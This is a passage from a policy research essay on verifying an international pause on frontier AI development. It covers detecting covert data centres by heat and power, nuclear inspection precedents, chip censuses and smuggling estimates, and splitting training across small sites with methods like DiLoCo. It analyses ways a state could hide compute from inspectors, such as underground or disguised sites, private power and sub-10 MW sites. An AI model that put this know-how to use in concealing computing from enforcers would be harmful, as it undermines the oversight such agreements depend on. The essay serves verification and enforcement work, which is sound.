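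Other kinds of sensing will probably reveal less. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays on cables inside the building, so someone monitoring internet traffic would see only occasional downloads and uploads. Instruments placed near the building can pick up the vibration of compressors and fans. These instruments can help confirm a suspicion about a particular site but are of little use for searching a country.

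### More computing behind the same signature

A data centre's heat and electricity use depend on its power, but a pause limits computing, and newer chips are quickly increasing the computing done per watt. According to Epoch AI, Google's Omaha site had 237 MW of IT power for about 199,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 1.2 kW each. Epoch AI projects 395 MW for 904,000 H100-equivalents in 2028, or 0.44 kW each.

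Those averages include older chips, so they understate the change. Each of the five buildings has about 79 MW of IT power. If the earlier buildings keep their original chips, the new capacity in each building is as follows.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents added | kW for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1.6 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 0.71 |
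| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 0.26 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 0.20 |

The fifth building would do ten times as much computing as the first on the same power. The last two rows are uncertain because Google had cleared the land but not started construction by May 2026, and Epoch AI has to guess which chips Google will install.

If satellites miss sites below 10 MW, this trend raises the amount of computing that can go undetected. At the 2026 average for Omaha, a 10 MW site holds about 8,400 H100-equivalents. At the projected average for 2028 it holds about 23,000, and with the chips projected for the fifth building, about 51,000. A computing threshold that enforcers could police by satellite in 2026 might therefore be several times too low to police that way in 2028, even with equally good satellites.

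The largest commercial sites are becoming more conspicuous because companies are adding chips faster than the chips are becoming energy-efficient. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The highest power at any single site has doubled about every ten months. Colossus 2, the current leader, has an IT power of 1,246 MW, more than a hundred times the 10 MW limit. Epoch AI concludes that a project on this scale would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. That is convincing for a project that aims to match the commercial frontier at a single site, but a covert project under a pause might succeed at a much smaller scale.

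A covert project would gain from better chips only if it could get them. The projections for Omaha assume that factories keep making new generations of chips and that Google keeps buying them. If a pause brought all new chips under control, a covert project would have to use chips it had hidden beforehand, and its power use per unit of computing would stay about where it was when the pause began. Its footprint would keep shrinking only if it could divert new chips or make its own.

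How much computing a data centre can do with a given amount of power also depends on whose chips it uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power for about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2.1 kW each, nearly twice the 2026 average for Omaha. With those chips, a 10 MW site would hold only about 4,800 H100-equivalents.

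## Deliberate concealment and how hidden weapons facilities were found

The size limits in the previous section come from data centres whose owners weren't hiding them. A state with a covert project could have its army, construction firms and power companies help hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect a site at the top of that range to be difficult to conceal.

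That conclusion leaves open how likely such a site would be to escape notice, and Koopmanschap and Barten call active concealment under-investigated. A similar uncertainty complicated negotiations over a nuclear test ban. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how a country could weaken the seismic signal of a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the trick would be and what would happen to a country caught trying it. The claim that a state could hide 100,000 chips needs the same scrutiny, because every way of hiding a data centre leaves some traces in place and may create new ones.

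### Hiding the building, the power and the heat

Building underground hides the size and layout of a data centre from satellites and can put much of its cooling equipment out of sight. The digging is harder to hide because it leaves heaps of rock, access roads and tunnel entrances, and intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods of detecting it. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, caution that these methods may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction, so a state might pass the work off as a mine. The surrounding rock can't absorb megawatts of heat indefinitely, so a buried data centre also needs air shafts or water pipes to the surface, and their outlets will be warm.

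Disguising a data centre as part of a factory complex is probably easier. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* points out that the equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and that staff coming and going would not raise suspicion. The rest of the complex also explains the heavy power use and large cooling units, so satellite images and electricity records become less useful, even in combination.

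Enforcers might still notice that a smelter was using far more electricity than its output of metal could explain. They could also trace purchases, since data centres contain many specialised components besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching suppliers' public statements and private records for signs of hidden sites, but acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden site whose operators were good at keeping secrets.

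Building a hidden facility on a military base gives it guards, closed airspace and an excuse for secrecy. The base keeps out inspectors and passers-by, but satellites can still photograph it, and foreign intelligence agencies have other reasons to watch new military construction.

A site with its own power supply does not appear in the utility's records. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each, slightly more than the round figure in the previous section. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much electricity, and the US Navy has at least 100 reactors of various sizes. Scher and Thiergart therefore think a state could secretly set up a power supply this large, though not easily.

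Generating power on site makes the heat problem worse. A reactor typically turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so one that supplied 130 MW would add roughly 260 MW of waste heat. Gas turbines also produce hot exhaust, and they need a pipeline or constant fuel deliveries.

The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 study by scientific advisers to the US government, describes two nuclear plants that can be compared with these figures. Each would make enough material for about ten bombs a year.

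| Facility | Approximate heat output |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges | 0.3 MW |
| 10,000 H100s | 13 MW |
| 100,000 H100s | 130 MW |
| Reactor for making plutonium | 250 MW |
| 100,000 H100s with their own reactor | 390 MW |

The National Academies considered it practically impossible to hide a plutonium reactor, because infrared sensors on satellites would detect its heat. They thought a centrifuge plant would be much easier to conceal, since it uses no more power than many large commercial buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 40 times as much heat as the centrifuge plant, and one with 100,000 gives off about half as much as the reactor. A state would therefore find it hard to hide a large data centre from infrared sensors and would probably have to disguise it as another kind of facility that gives off a lot of heat.

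The sea could hide the heat from an underwater data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* calculates that even a slow current would keep the surface above a 200 MW site within 0.3°C of normal, which is within natural variation. But the site would need pressure-resistant capsules that only a small number of shipyards could build and a power cable that perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world could lay. The study therefore rates underwater sites as less likely than underground or disguised ones.

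Maintenance is the other obstacle to running a site under water, and it is a problem on land too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s would have an interruption every half hour. Many repairs are manual, such as reseating a cable connector or cleaning dust off an optical fibre. A hidden site would need technicians and spare parts for as long as it operated, so people and deliveries would keep arriving after the builders had left.

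### Iraq, Iran and Syria

The best-documented cases of states hiding industrial plants from inspectors come from nuclear weapons programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed the agency's record and found that its early safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared sites. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under inspection.

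Iraq hid the scale of its programme for about ten years. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), estimate that between 1981 and 1991 the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5–10 billion. Some of the secret work took place in buildings next to those IAEA inspectors were visiting.

Foreign governments already had suspicions. Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor in 1981, and according to the National Academies there was considerable evidence of a build-up during the 1980s. But a 1992 IAEA article describes years of press speculation with "no hard information". The full programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit UN inspectors as a condition of the ceasefire.

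By then Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb, according to Davis and Kay. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, reports that Iraq was close to completing a bomb design but had not yet surveyed a test site.

Iraq enriched uranium mainly by electromagnetic separation, which should have been easy to detect because it releases far more uranium into its surroundings than centrifuges do. However, the IAEA did not start taking environmental samples until after the Gulf War, when it concluded that its existing agreements had always allowed this.

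In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment site at **Natanz**. Public evidence of a secret centrifuge programme had begun to emerge by 1995, about seven years earlier. The group may not have been the first to find the site; an article by the arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis, cited by Baker, disputes its claim to the discovery. In 2003 Iran let the IAEA into a pilot plant still under construction. The National Academies say the programme was discovered well before Iran had made a weapon or a significant amount of highly enriched uranium.

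**Fordow** is a later Iranian enrichment plant, inside a mountain on a Revolutionary Guard base near the city of Qom. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* dates the start of construction to between 2002 and 2004, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2009) dates the covered tunnel entrances to the same years. Iran claims it started building in 2007, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear security. Documents from an Iranian archive, seized in 2018, contradict that claim. The Institute for Science and International Security says the documents link the site to Iran's earlier weapons programme, a connection Western intelligence had apparently missed.

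Iran's attempt to protect the site helped to expose it. In 2006 the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain, according to Ghosh's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*, which draws on an interview with the agency's director. Analysts wondered what the missiles were defending, and satellite images then showed extensive digging. Western agencies were already looking for a second enrichment plant, but Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* describes Qom as one of several suspect places at that stage.

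The CIA became highly confident of what Fordow was only in 2009. That September, Iran admitted to the plant in a letter to the IAEA as Western governments were about to reveal it. *Iran nuclear program*, in The Christian Science Monitor, recounts that inspectors who visited the next month found construction well advanced but none of the roughly 3,000 planned centrifuges in place. Fordow had therefore gone unnoticed for about two to four years, and foreign agencies needed another three years to be sure what it was.

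**Al-Kibar** was a building in the Syrian desert that Israel bombed in September 2007. In April 2008, US intelligence officials showed photographs taken inside it and said it was a nuclear reactor that Syria had begun building in 2001 and that had been close to operating. If they were right, Syria had hidden it from the IAEA for about six years. Several years after the bombing, the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor.

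Al-Kibar shows a weakness in the National Academies' claim that heat would reveal a reactor. Reactors and data centres give off that heat only once they are running, and by then their builders have finished most of the work.

### What the detection record can establish

Baker found that none of these secret programmes produced a weapon before other governments discovered it or the country running it abandoned it. North Korea did build nuclear weapons, but only after it had publicly withdrawn from the treaty that forbade them. IAEA inspectors had found years earlier that it was under-reporting its plutonium.

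The early safeguards failed partly because their designers never meant them to find secret sites. Negotiators had assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report such sites, and that governments would never accept inspectors with wide access. After Iraq, dozens of states signed Additional Protocols, which let the IAEA investigate suspicious locations, often at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no major failure under this stronger system, but it has had little testing, since no state is known to have tried to build a secret enrichment plant or similar facility while under it. The IAEA also still depends on intelligence agencies for tips on where to look.

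The National Academies reviewed the American intelligence record and were more positive. In every known case, they write, the United States learned of a foreign weapons programme relatively early and well before that country had a bomb. This is compatible with the surprise in Iraq, because it is easier to learn that a programme exists than to learn its size. For example, US analysts identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese test, but they underestimated its capacity and judged it still three years from operating. The plant supplied the uranium for that test.

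Both reviews can count only the programmes that someone eventually discovered. Baker doubts that many successful ones remain secret, partly because a country gains deterrence and prestige by revealing that it has the bomb. That reason may not apply to AI, since a state could use a model for research or espionage without revealing that it exists.

The National Academies were less confident about finding material that a country had already made and left out of its declaration. Inspectors can compare a declaration with old production records, but the records are never exact. Suppose a country has 100 tons of bomb material and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tons. If the country leaves out 0.4 tons, inspectors have only a 6% chance of detecting the omission from the records. By the same calculation, leaving out 2 tons would raise the chance to 50%.

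On this basis, the National Academies judged that the United States and Russia could each hide enough material for several hundred weapons. Britain, France and China could hide enough for one or two dozen, and India, Israel and Pakistan enough for one or two at most. These estimates cover material that the accounts alone would not reveal. A defector or spy might still expose it.

Undeclared AI chips resemble a hidden stock of bomb material while they are switched off, because a warehouse full of them gives off no heat. Turning hidden bomb material into weapons takes relatively little further work, and a state willing to take safety risks could assemble them in almost any large building. But chips are useful to a covert project only if it runs them, perhaps for months. A state could therefore hide 100,000 chips more easily than it could hide their use.

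### How data centres differ from nuclear plants

Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, governments could verify rules on large-scale AI development as successfully as they have verified nuclear agreements. But the argument is mostly about chips that inspectors can reach, so it is less reassuring about hidden sites.

Uranium enrichment leaves physical evidence that computing does not. Inspectors can wipe a wall with filter paper and test the dust for enriched uranium, and they have found it in Iran's centrifuge plant. Baker reports that later samples from three undeclared Iranian sites also contained man-made uranium particles, which Iran struggled to explain. If a state removed the chips from a secret data centre before inspectors arrived, the inspectors might find only an empty hall with an unusually large power supply. A delay of a few weeks could therefore harm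 an AI investigation more than a nuclear one.

Sampling doesn't help nuclear inspectors much in finding unknown sites, so the lack of particles from AI development matters less there. The National Academies cite an IAEA study of a centrifuge plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year. The plant would release at most about a gram of enriched uranium annually, and in an area of a million square kilometres, a network of 26 air-sampling stations would have a high chance of detecting it in only a tiny fraction of the area. Like AI enforcers, nuclear inspectors have to rely mainly on satellites, evidence of purchases and informants to find a suspicious building.

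The supply of equipment and materials is easier to control for AI than for nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories needed to make AI chips, whereas many countries have uranium ore. Iraq could fall back on an old, inefficient way of enriching uranium. A state without advanced chips could similarly try to use older ones, but it would need more of them and more power, which would make its site easier to find. Scher and Thiergart therefore trust chip tracking more than the detection of secret data centres. However, controls on new chips can't recover those that a state has already hidden.

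Data centres also have many innocent uses. Baker notes that states generally have no peaceful reason to keep a nuclear facility secret, so finding one is strong evidence of a violation. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. Daley places AI clusters somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same vat might produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. Even with a register of declared AI chips, inspectors would have to enter an undeclared building to see whether it held AI chips, and its owner might refuse them entry to protect commercial or military secrets.

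I think the biggest difference between covert AI projects and hidden weapons programs is speed. After ten years of work, Iraq was still at least 18 months from having enough material for a bomb. The CIA took three years to become confident about Fordow, but Iran had not yet installed any centrifuges there. A covert project with 100,000 working H100s could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in about ten months. If analysts first noticed the site when the chips started running and then took as long as they did with Fordow, they would become confident more than two years after the run had finished.

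## Counting AI chips and estimating how many are missing

Many analysts would rather track AI chips than search for the buildings that hold them, because a data centre can look like a factory or an office block, while few other products resemble an AI chip and only a handful of companies can make one. If enforcers know how many chips exist and have located most of them, the number left over is the most that any covert project could own. They may also learn that chips are missing before anyone switches them on. They would still need satellites, electricity records and informants to find the missing chips.

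### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips and pays other companies to make them. TSMC uses ASML's extreme ultraviolet light machines to print the finest patterns onto discs of silicon, then cuts the discs into small rectangles called dies. According to MIRI, probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used to make most AI chips.

The die also needs high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. This memory consists of stacked chips that feed the die data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the die and the memory into one unit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC also dominates this step and has no competitor of comparable scale. Server makers such as Super Micro and Dell then build the finished chips into computers and ship them to data centres.

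Several companies handle parts of the same chip, so inspectors could check one company's records against another's. Suppose each chip uses five stacks of memory. If the memory makers delivered 5.5 million stacks and the packaging plant declared a million chips, someone would have to account for the other 500,000 stacks, enough for another 100,000 chips. MIRI also suggests putting cameras in the factories and counting components at each stage, including the defective ones that the factory is supposed to destroy.

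A state could avoid these checks with a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. They expect that even if simpler chips became good enough for dangerous work, the factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

China's own chip industry is a harder problem, because much of it lies outside the supply chain that the United States and its allies control. The Council on Foreign Relations report *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia, partly because export controls have left its manufacturer, SMIC, with older equipment. But a census would still have to count Huawei's inferior chips. On assumptions that the report calls very aggressive, Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026, and diverting 2% of them would be enough to supply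 a site with 40,000 chips. Foreign inspectors would need access to SMIC's plants to rule this out. *Introducing Plan A* envisages auditors from both countries in all the chip factories.

### Matching production, sales and locations

At its simplest, a census is a subtraction:

missing chips = chips produced − chips located − chips confirmed destroyed

Factory records show how many chips were made. Sales records from Nvidia and the server makers show who bought them, and inspectors would then visit the buyers to check whether the chips are there. Most inspections would be at a small number of sites. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, say about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that countries could declare.

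Epoch AI has attempted the first two steps with public data. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is their judgement of how much the further work would achieve, and they treat it as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

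That limit holds only if the known owners still have their chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has publicly shown where the other 50,000 went, and there may be an innocent explanation. A census that recorded only who owned the chips would have listed all 136,000 as traced.

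Inspectors would therefore have to see the chips and confirm their identity rather than rely on the label on the outside of a server, which is weak evidence of what is inside. Williams, writing in The Spectator, recounts prosecutors' allegations that front companies in Southeast Asia received servers, repackaged them and sent them on to China, with serial labels swapped along the way.

Small errors in the count also matter, because the world has so many chips. An error of 1% in 20.2 million is 202,000 chips, enough for two very large data centres. Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty with old stocks of bomb material, but they have to measure a bulk substance, and every measurement is slightly off. Chips are separate objects that inspectors can count exactly, so errors in the chip count would come mostly from poor records of chips that owners had scrapped, resold or lost.

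### Chips hidden beforehand and chips diverted later

A state that wanted a secret stock of chips could set them aside before an agreement took effect, while large purchases were still normal. Once tracking began, it would have to divert new chips on their way from the factory to a declared site. This would be harder than hoarding early, because inspectors could follow every new chip through packaging and installation, and the rules that Koopmanschap and Barten describe would by default forbid any transfer outside the system. For chips that already exist, enforcers have only the records that companies happened to keep.

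Long negotiations would make it easier to hoard chips early. A government that expected a census could start hoarding as soon as talks looked serious, and the AI Futures Project assumes in its estimates that China would start a year before the deal.

The hidden stock should shrink as chips wear out, although MIRI knows of no good estimate of how fast. A participant in the online discussion of Plan A thought that most chips break after about five years of use. If half fail every five years, a stock of 100,000 falls to 50,000 after five years and 25,000 after ten. But if the project also secretly obtains 5,000 new chips each year, it still has about 54,000 after ten years, and the newer ones may be faster. Good tracking of new chips therefore becomes more important the longer a pause lasts. A state that stores its chips and waits should also lose fewer of them, because chips in a warehouse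 should last longer than chips in constant use.

### The evidence from smuggling

Nobody has fully counted AI chips, so the best evidence of how many can go missing comes from the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

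Epoch AI collected indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 and added up the chips that smugglers had allegedly diverted or that had gone missing. The total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the computing capacity that China had imported legally or made itself. The Super Micro case (about 141,000) and the Megaspeed case (about 111,000) account for nearly 90% of the total.

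US prosecutors accuse several Super Micro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. According to the indictment, the company could not have used that many servers, and most of them went on to China through brokers. Prosecutors state explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China, and the allegations have yet to be proved in court. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the case became public, so other investigations may be under way in secret.

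Epoch AI then estimated how much smuggling went undetected. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists detected 25% of it, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. It chose this figure partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where about a quarter to a third of offences are detected. It also gave the allegations less than full weight, since some may be false and some chips may not have arrived.

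In a simplified version of the calculation, counting three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If 80% of the reporting is accurate, about 153,000 remain. Dividing that number by the detection rate gives the estimated total, including undetected chips, so halving the assumed rate doubles the estimate.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
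|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI ran the full calculation many times with randomly drawn values and got a median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone could account for almost all of that spread, and it can't be worked out from the cases themselves.

Its second method starts from the market inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times counted nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One seller told the Times about a single order for 2,000 chips. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by annual sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a broker. This gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3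 million.

Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's, and is close to what xAI owned at the time.

Other estimates are similar to Epoch AI's but not independent of it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that figure to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI borrowed much of its market model from CNAS, so an error in the assumed sales per seller would affect all three estimates. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because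 it thinks more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell models.

### Trade figures and official statements from 2026

The most recent evidence suggests that smuggling continued on a large scale. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes 1 kilowatt each. The number would be about 1.15 million at 1.3 kilowatts each, the figure Scher and Thiergart allow for an H100 and its share of the site.

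SemiAnalysis keeps its own rough count, and for years it has found more chips leaving the factories than it can locate in data centres outside China. Some of the gap appears in public trade statistics, where China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures.

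Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, share a customs code with AI servers. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the servers shipped under this code are AI servers because shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. They find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips, well short of a million. The rest of their estimate is harder for outsiders to check because it depends on private data and on shipments through other countries, including the United States.

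Officials and the industry now accept that AI chips are being smuggled. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a US government statement that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, had bought banned Blackwell systems and rented computing abroad. PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* reports that Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* adds that Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Huang's admission is significant because Nvidia has the best sales records, but it doesn't establish how many chips have been smuggled.

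Huawei got around the controls earlier in the supply chain by using shell companies to buy dies from TSMC, which was not allowed to make them for Huawei. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites government officials who said that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies, enough for about a million of its Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases doesn't include these dies.

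The Huawei case shows the risk of relying on chokepoints. TSMC knew how many dies it had made and where it had sent them, but not who the real customer was. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes a US rule that makes chip factories investigate the companies that order from them. But in July 2026, the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* from C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, still listed the screening requirements for overseas factories as unresolved.

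### Would a strict regime leak as much?

The record of chip smuggling comes from an export-control system with large gaps. In June 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026) criticised new guidance that let companies keep running restricted hardware they had bought without a licence. The guidance also did not require chip makers to check whether their orders were going to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Dmitri Alperovitch argued that the government relied too heavily on criminal cases, which are slow and require a high standard of proof, and should use civil fines more often.

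A pause with a census would close several of these gaps. Owners would have to show inspectors where each chip was, and a chip missing without explanation would count as a violation even if no one could prove who had moved it. Megaspeed would have had to show inspectors the 50,000 chips. The industry can also react quickly once it takes the problem seriously. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks froze loans for related projects.

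China would also be a party to the agreement. Many buyers in China now have to hide their chips from Washington but have little reason to hide them from Beijing. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced some of the smuggling routes through Chinese government records. C4ADS found procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 in which universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. If Beijing wanted to comply, it could probably find and declare most of the smuggled chips.

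If China didn't want to comply with a pause, smuggled chips would be an obvious starting point for a covert project, because American sales records don't show where they went. A state could also hide chips better than smugglers do. Journalists found the Chinese sellers because they were looking for customers, which a secret government project wouldn't need to do. A state could also order companies and customs officers to falsify records. The 25% detection rate that Epoch AI assumes for smuggling may therefore be too high for a state's own programme, even though a strict pause would bring more thorough searches.

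The smuggling record is strong evidence that a state could acquire hundreds of thousands of hidden chips if it began before an agreement, but much weaker evidence that smuggling would continue at the same rate afterwards, when every new chip would have a known destination with an inspector present.

### Comparing the estimates of hidden chips

Published estimates of the hidden stock range from 10,000 to about three million chips, but they refer to different dates and count different things. The table converts each to a share of the world's AI computing. The world total used for the end of 2025 is about 22 million H100-equivalents, which is implied by Epoch AI's statement that 660,000 was 3%. The total used for Plan A is the 200 million H100-equivalents that the AI Futures Project assumes for the start of 2029. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate is instead a share of 20.2 million chips, because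 they count chips rather than H100-equivalents.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Amount | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Chips that escape monitoring under its agreement | 10,000–500,000 | 0.05–2.3% |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips with no traceable owner | About 1 million | 5% |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million | 1.3–7% |
| AI Futures Project | Chips China could divert before a deal in 2029 | 200,000–2.8 million | 0.1–1.4% |

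MIRI's range is one researcher's guess, and the researcher says that nobody knows the true number. It covers chips that would still be missing after a determined search, including chips not designed for AI, such as gaming hardware that a project might pool and modify. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure should be higher because it describes the situation before any inspections. Epoch AI's figure includes chips that investigators already know about, and most of the rest may be running in ordinary Chinese data centres.

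In a supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimates how much AI computing China could divert if it started a year early, did so competently, and faced an equally competent American effort to stop it. Its 80% confidence interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing, with a median of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate covers chips China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, so American officials might still have strong suspicions. The median also doesn't account for detection after the deal begins. In the version of the scenario where China runs a covert project, the planners give it about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

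These numbers are much larger than MIRI's mainly because the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* sets the deal in 2029, when the world has about nine times as much AI computing as it had at the end of 2025. The same 0.1% to 1.4% of the 2025 stock would be 22,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents, which is entirely within MIRI's range, so the two groups largely agree about what share of chips a state could hide.

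*Introducing Plan A* claims that the planners could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be three million H100-equivalents in 2029, twice the supplement's median estimate and slightly above the top of its range. The simplest way to reconcile the two figures is to read 98.5% as a cautious minimum. The supplement's median implies that enforcers would account for about 99.25%.

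*Introducing Plan A* also makes the much stronger claim that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. China had about 9% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. With the same share in 2029, it would own about 18 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of those would be 270,000. A hidden stock of 1.5 million would be about 8% of China's chips, so the supplement's estimate supports confidence that about 92% would be under audit, unless China's share of the world total grows a great deal.

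Plan A also assumes better enforcement than exists now. Its median of 0.75% is a quarter of the 3% that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already moved to China. Some of that 3% has since been discovered, so enforcement would need to improve less than fourfold, but no government has yet shown that it can keep losses that low.

If an agreement had begun at the end of 2025 and the same 0.75% had escaped the count, the hidden stock would have been about 165,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^27 FLOP training run in six months if all the chips could work together. By 2029, the same percentage would amount to nine times as much computing power. This growth matters less under Plan A, because the declared projects would grow too and the hidden one would still have under 1% of the total. The absolute number matters more under a prohibition, because the declared projects do not advance, and each year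 of delay before the census adds to it.

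## Spreading training and inference over many small sites

A stock of 165,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide in one building, but satellites and electricity records are likely to miss sites of a few megawatts or less. A covert project therefore has a reason to split its chips among small sites. How much it would lose depends on how often the chips have to exchange data.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training runs in which a large company links several big data centres from those in which many small participants pool their computers over the internet. A covert project could fall anywhere between the two.

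### Why training normally needs fast links

Developers usually divide the work by data-parallel training. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the examples. At the end of a step, each group has calculated a list of small changes to the weights. The groups average their lists and apply the result before the next step begins, so all the copies stay identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that this exchange can happen several times a second. Data centres handle it with links of 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) or more, while a typical home connection uploads at about 0.06 Gbit/s.

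Suppose a model has 50 billion weights and the change to each one takes four bytes. Each update is then 200 gigabytes (GB), or 1,600 gigabits, and takes about 27 minutes (1,600 seconds) to cross a 1 Gbit/s line. If the chips needed ten seconds to compute a step, they would be idle more than 99% of the time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

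DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchange much less frequent. Each site trains its own copy for a set number of steps without contacting the others. It then compares its weights with the ones it started from and sends only the difference. With M sites:

average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum over all sites of (starting weights − current weights)

The system updates the starting weights with this average, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site resumes training from the updated weights. If the sites do this every 500 steps, the 27-minute transfer adds only about 3 seconds per step.

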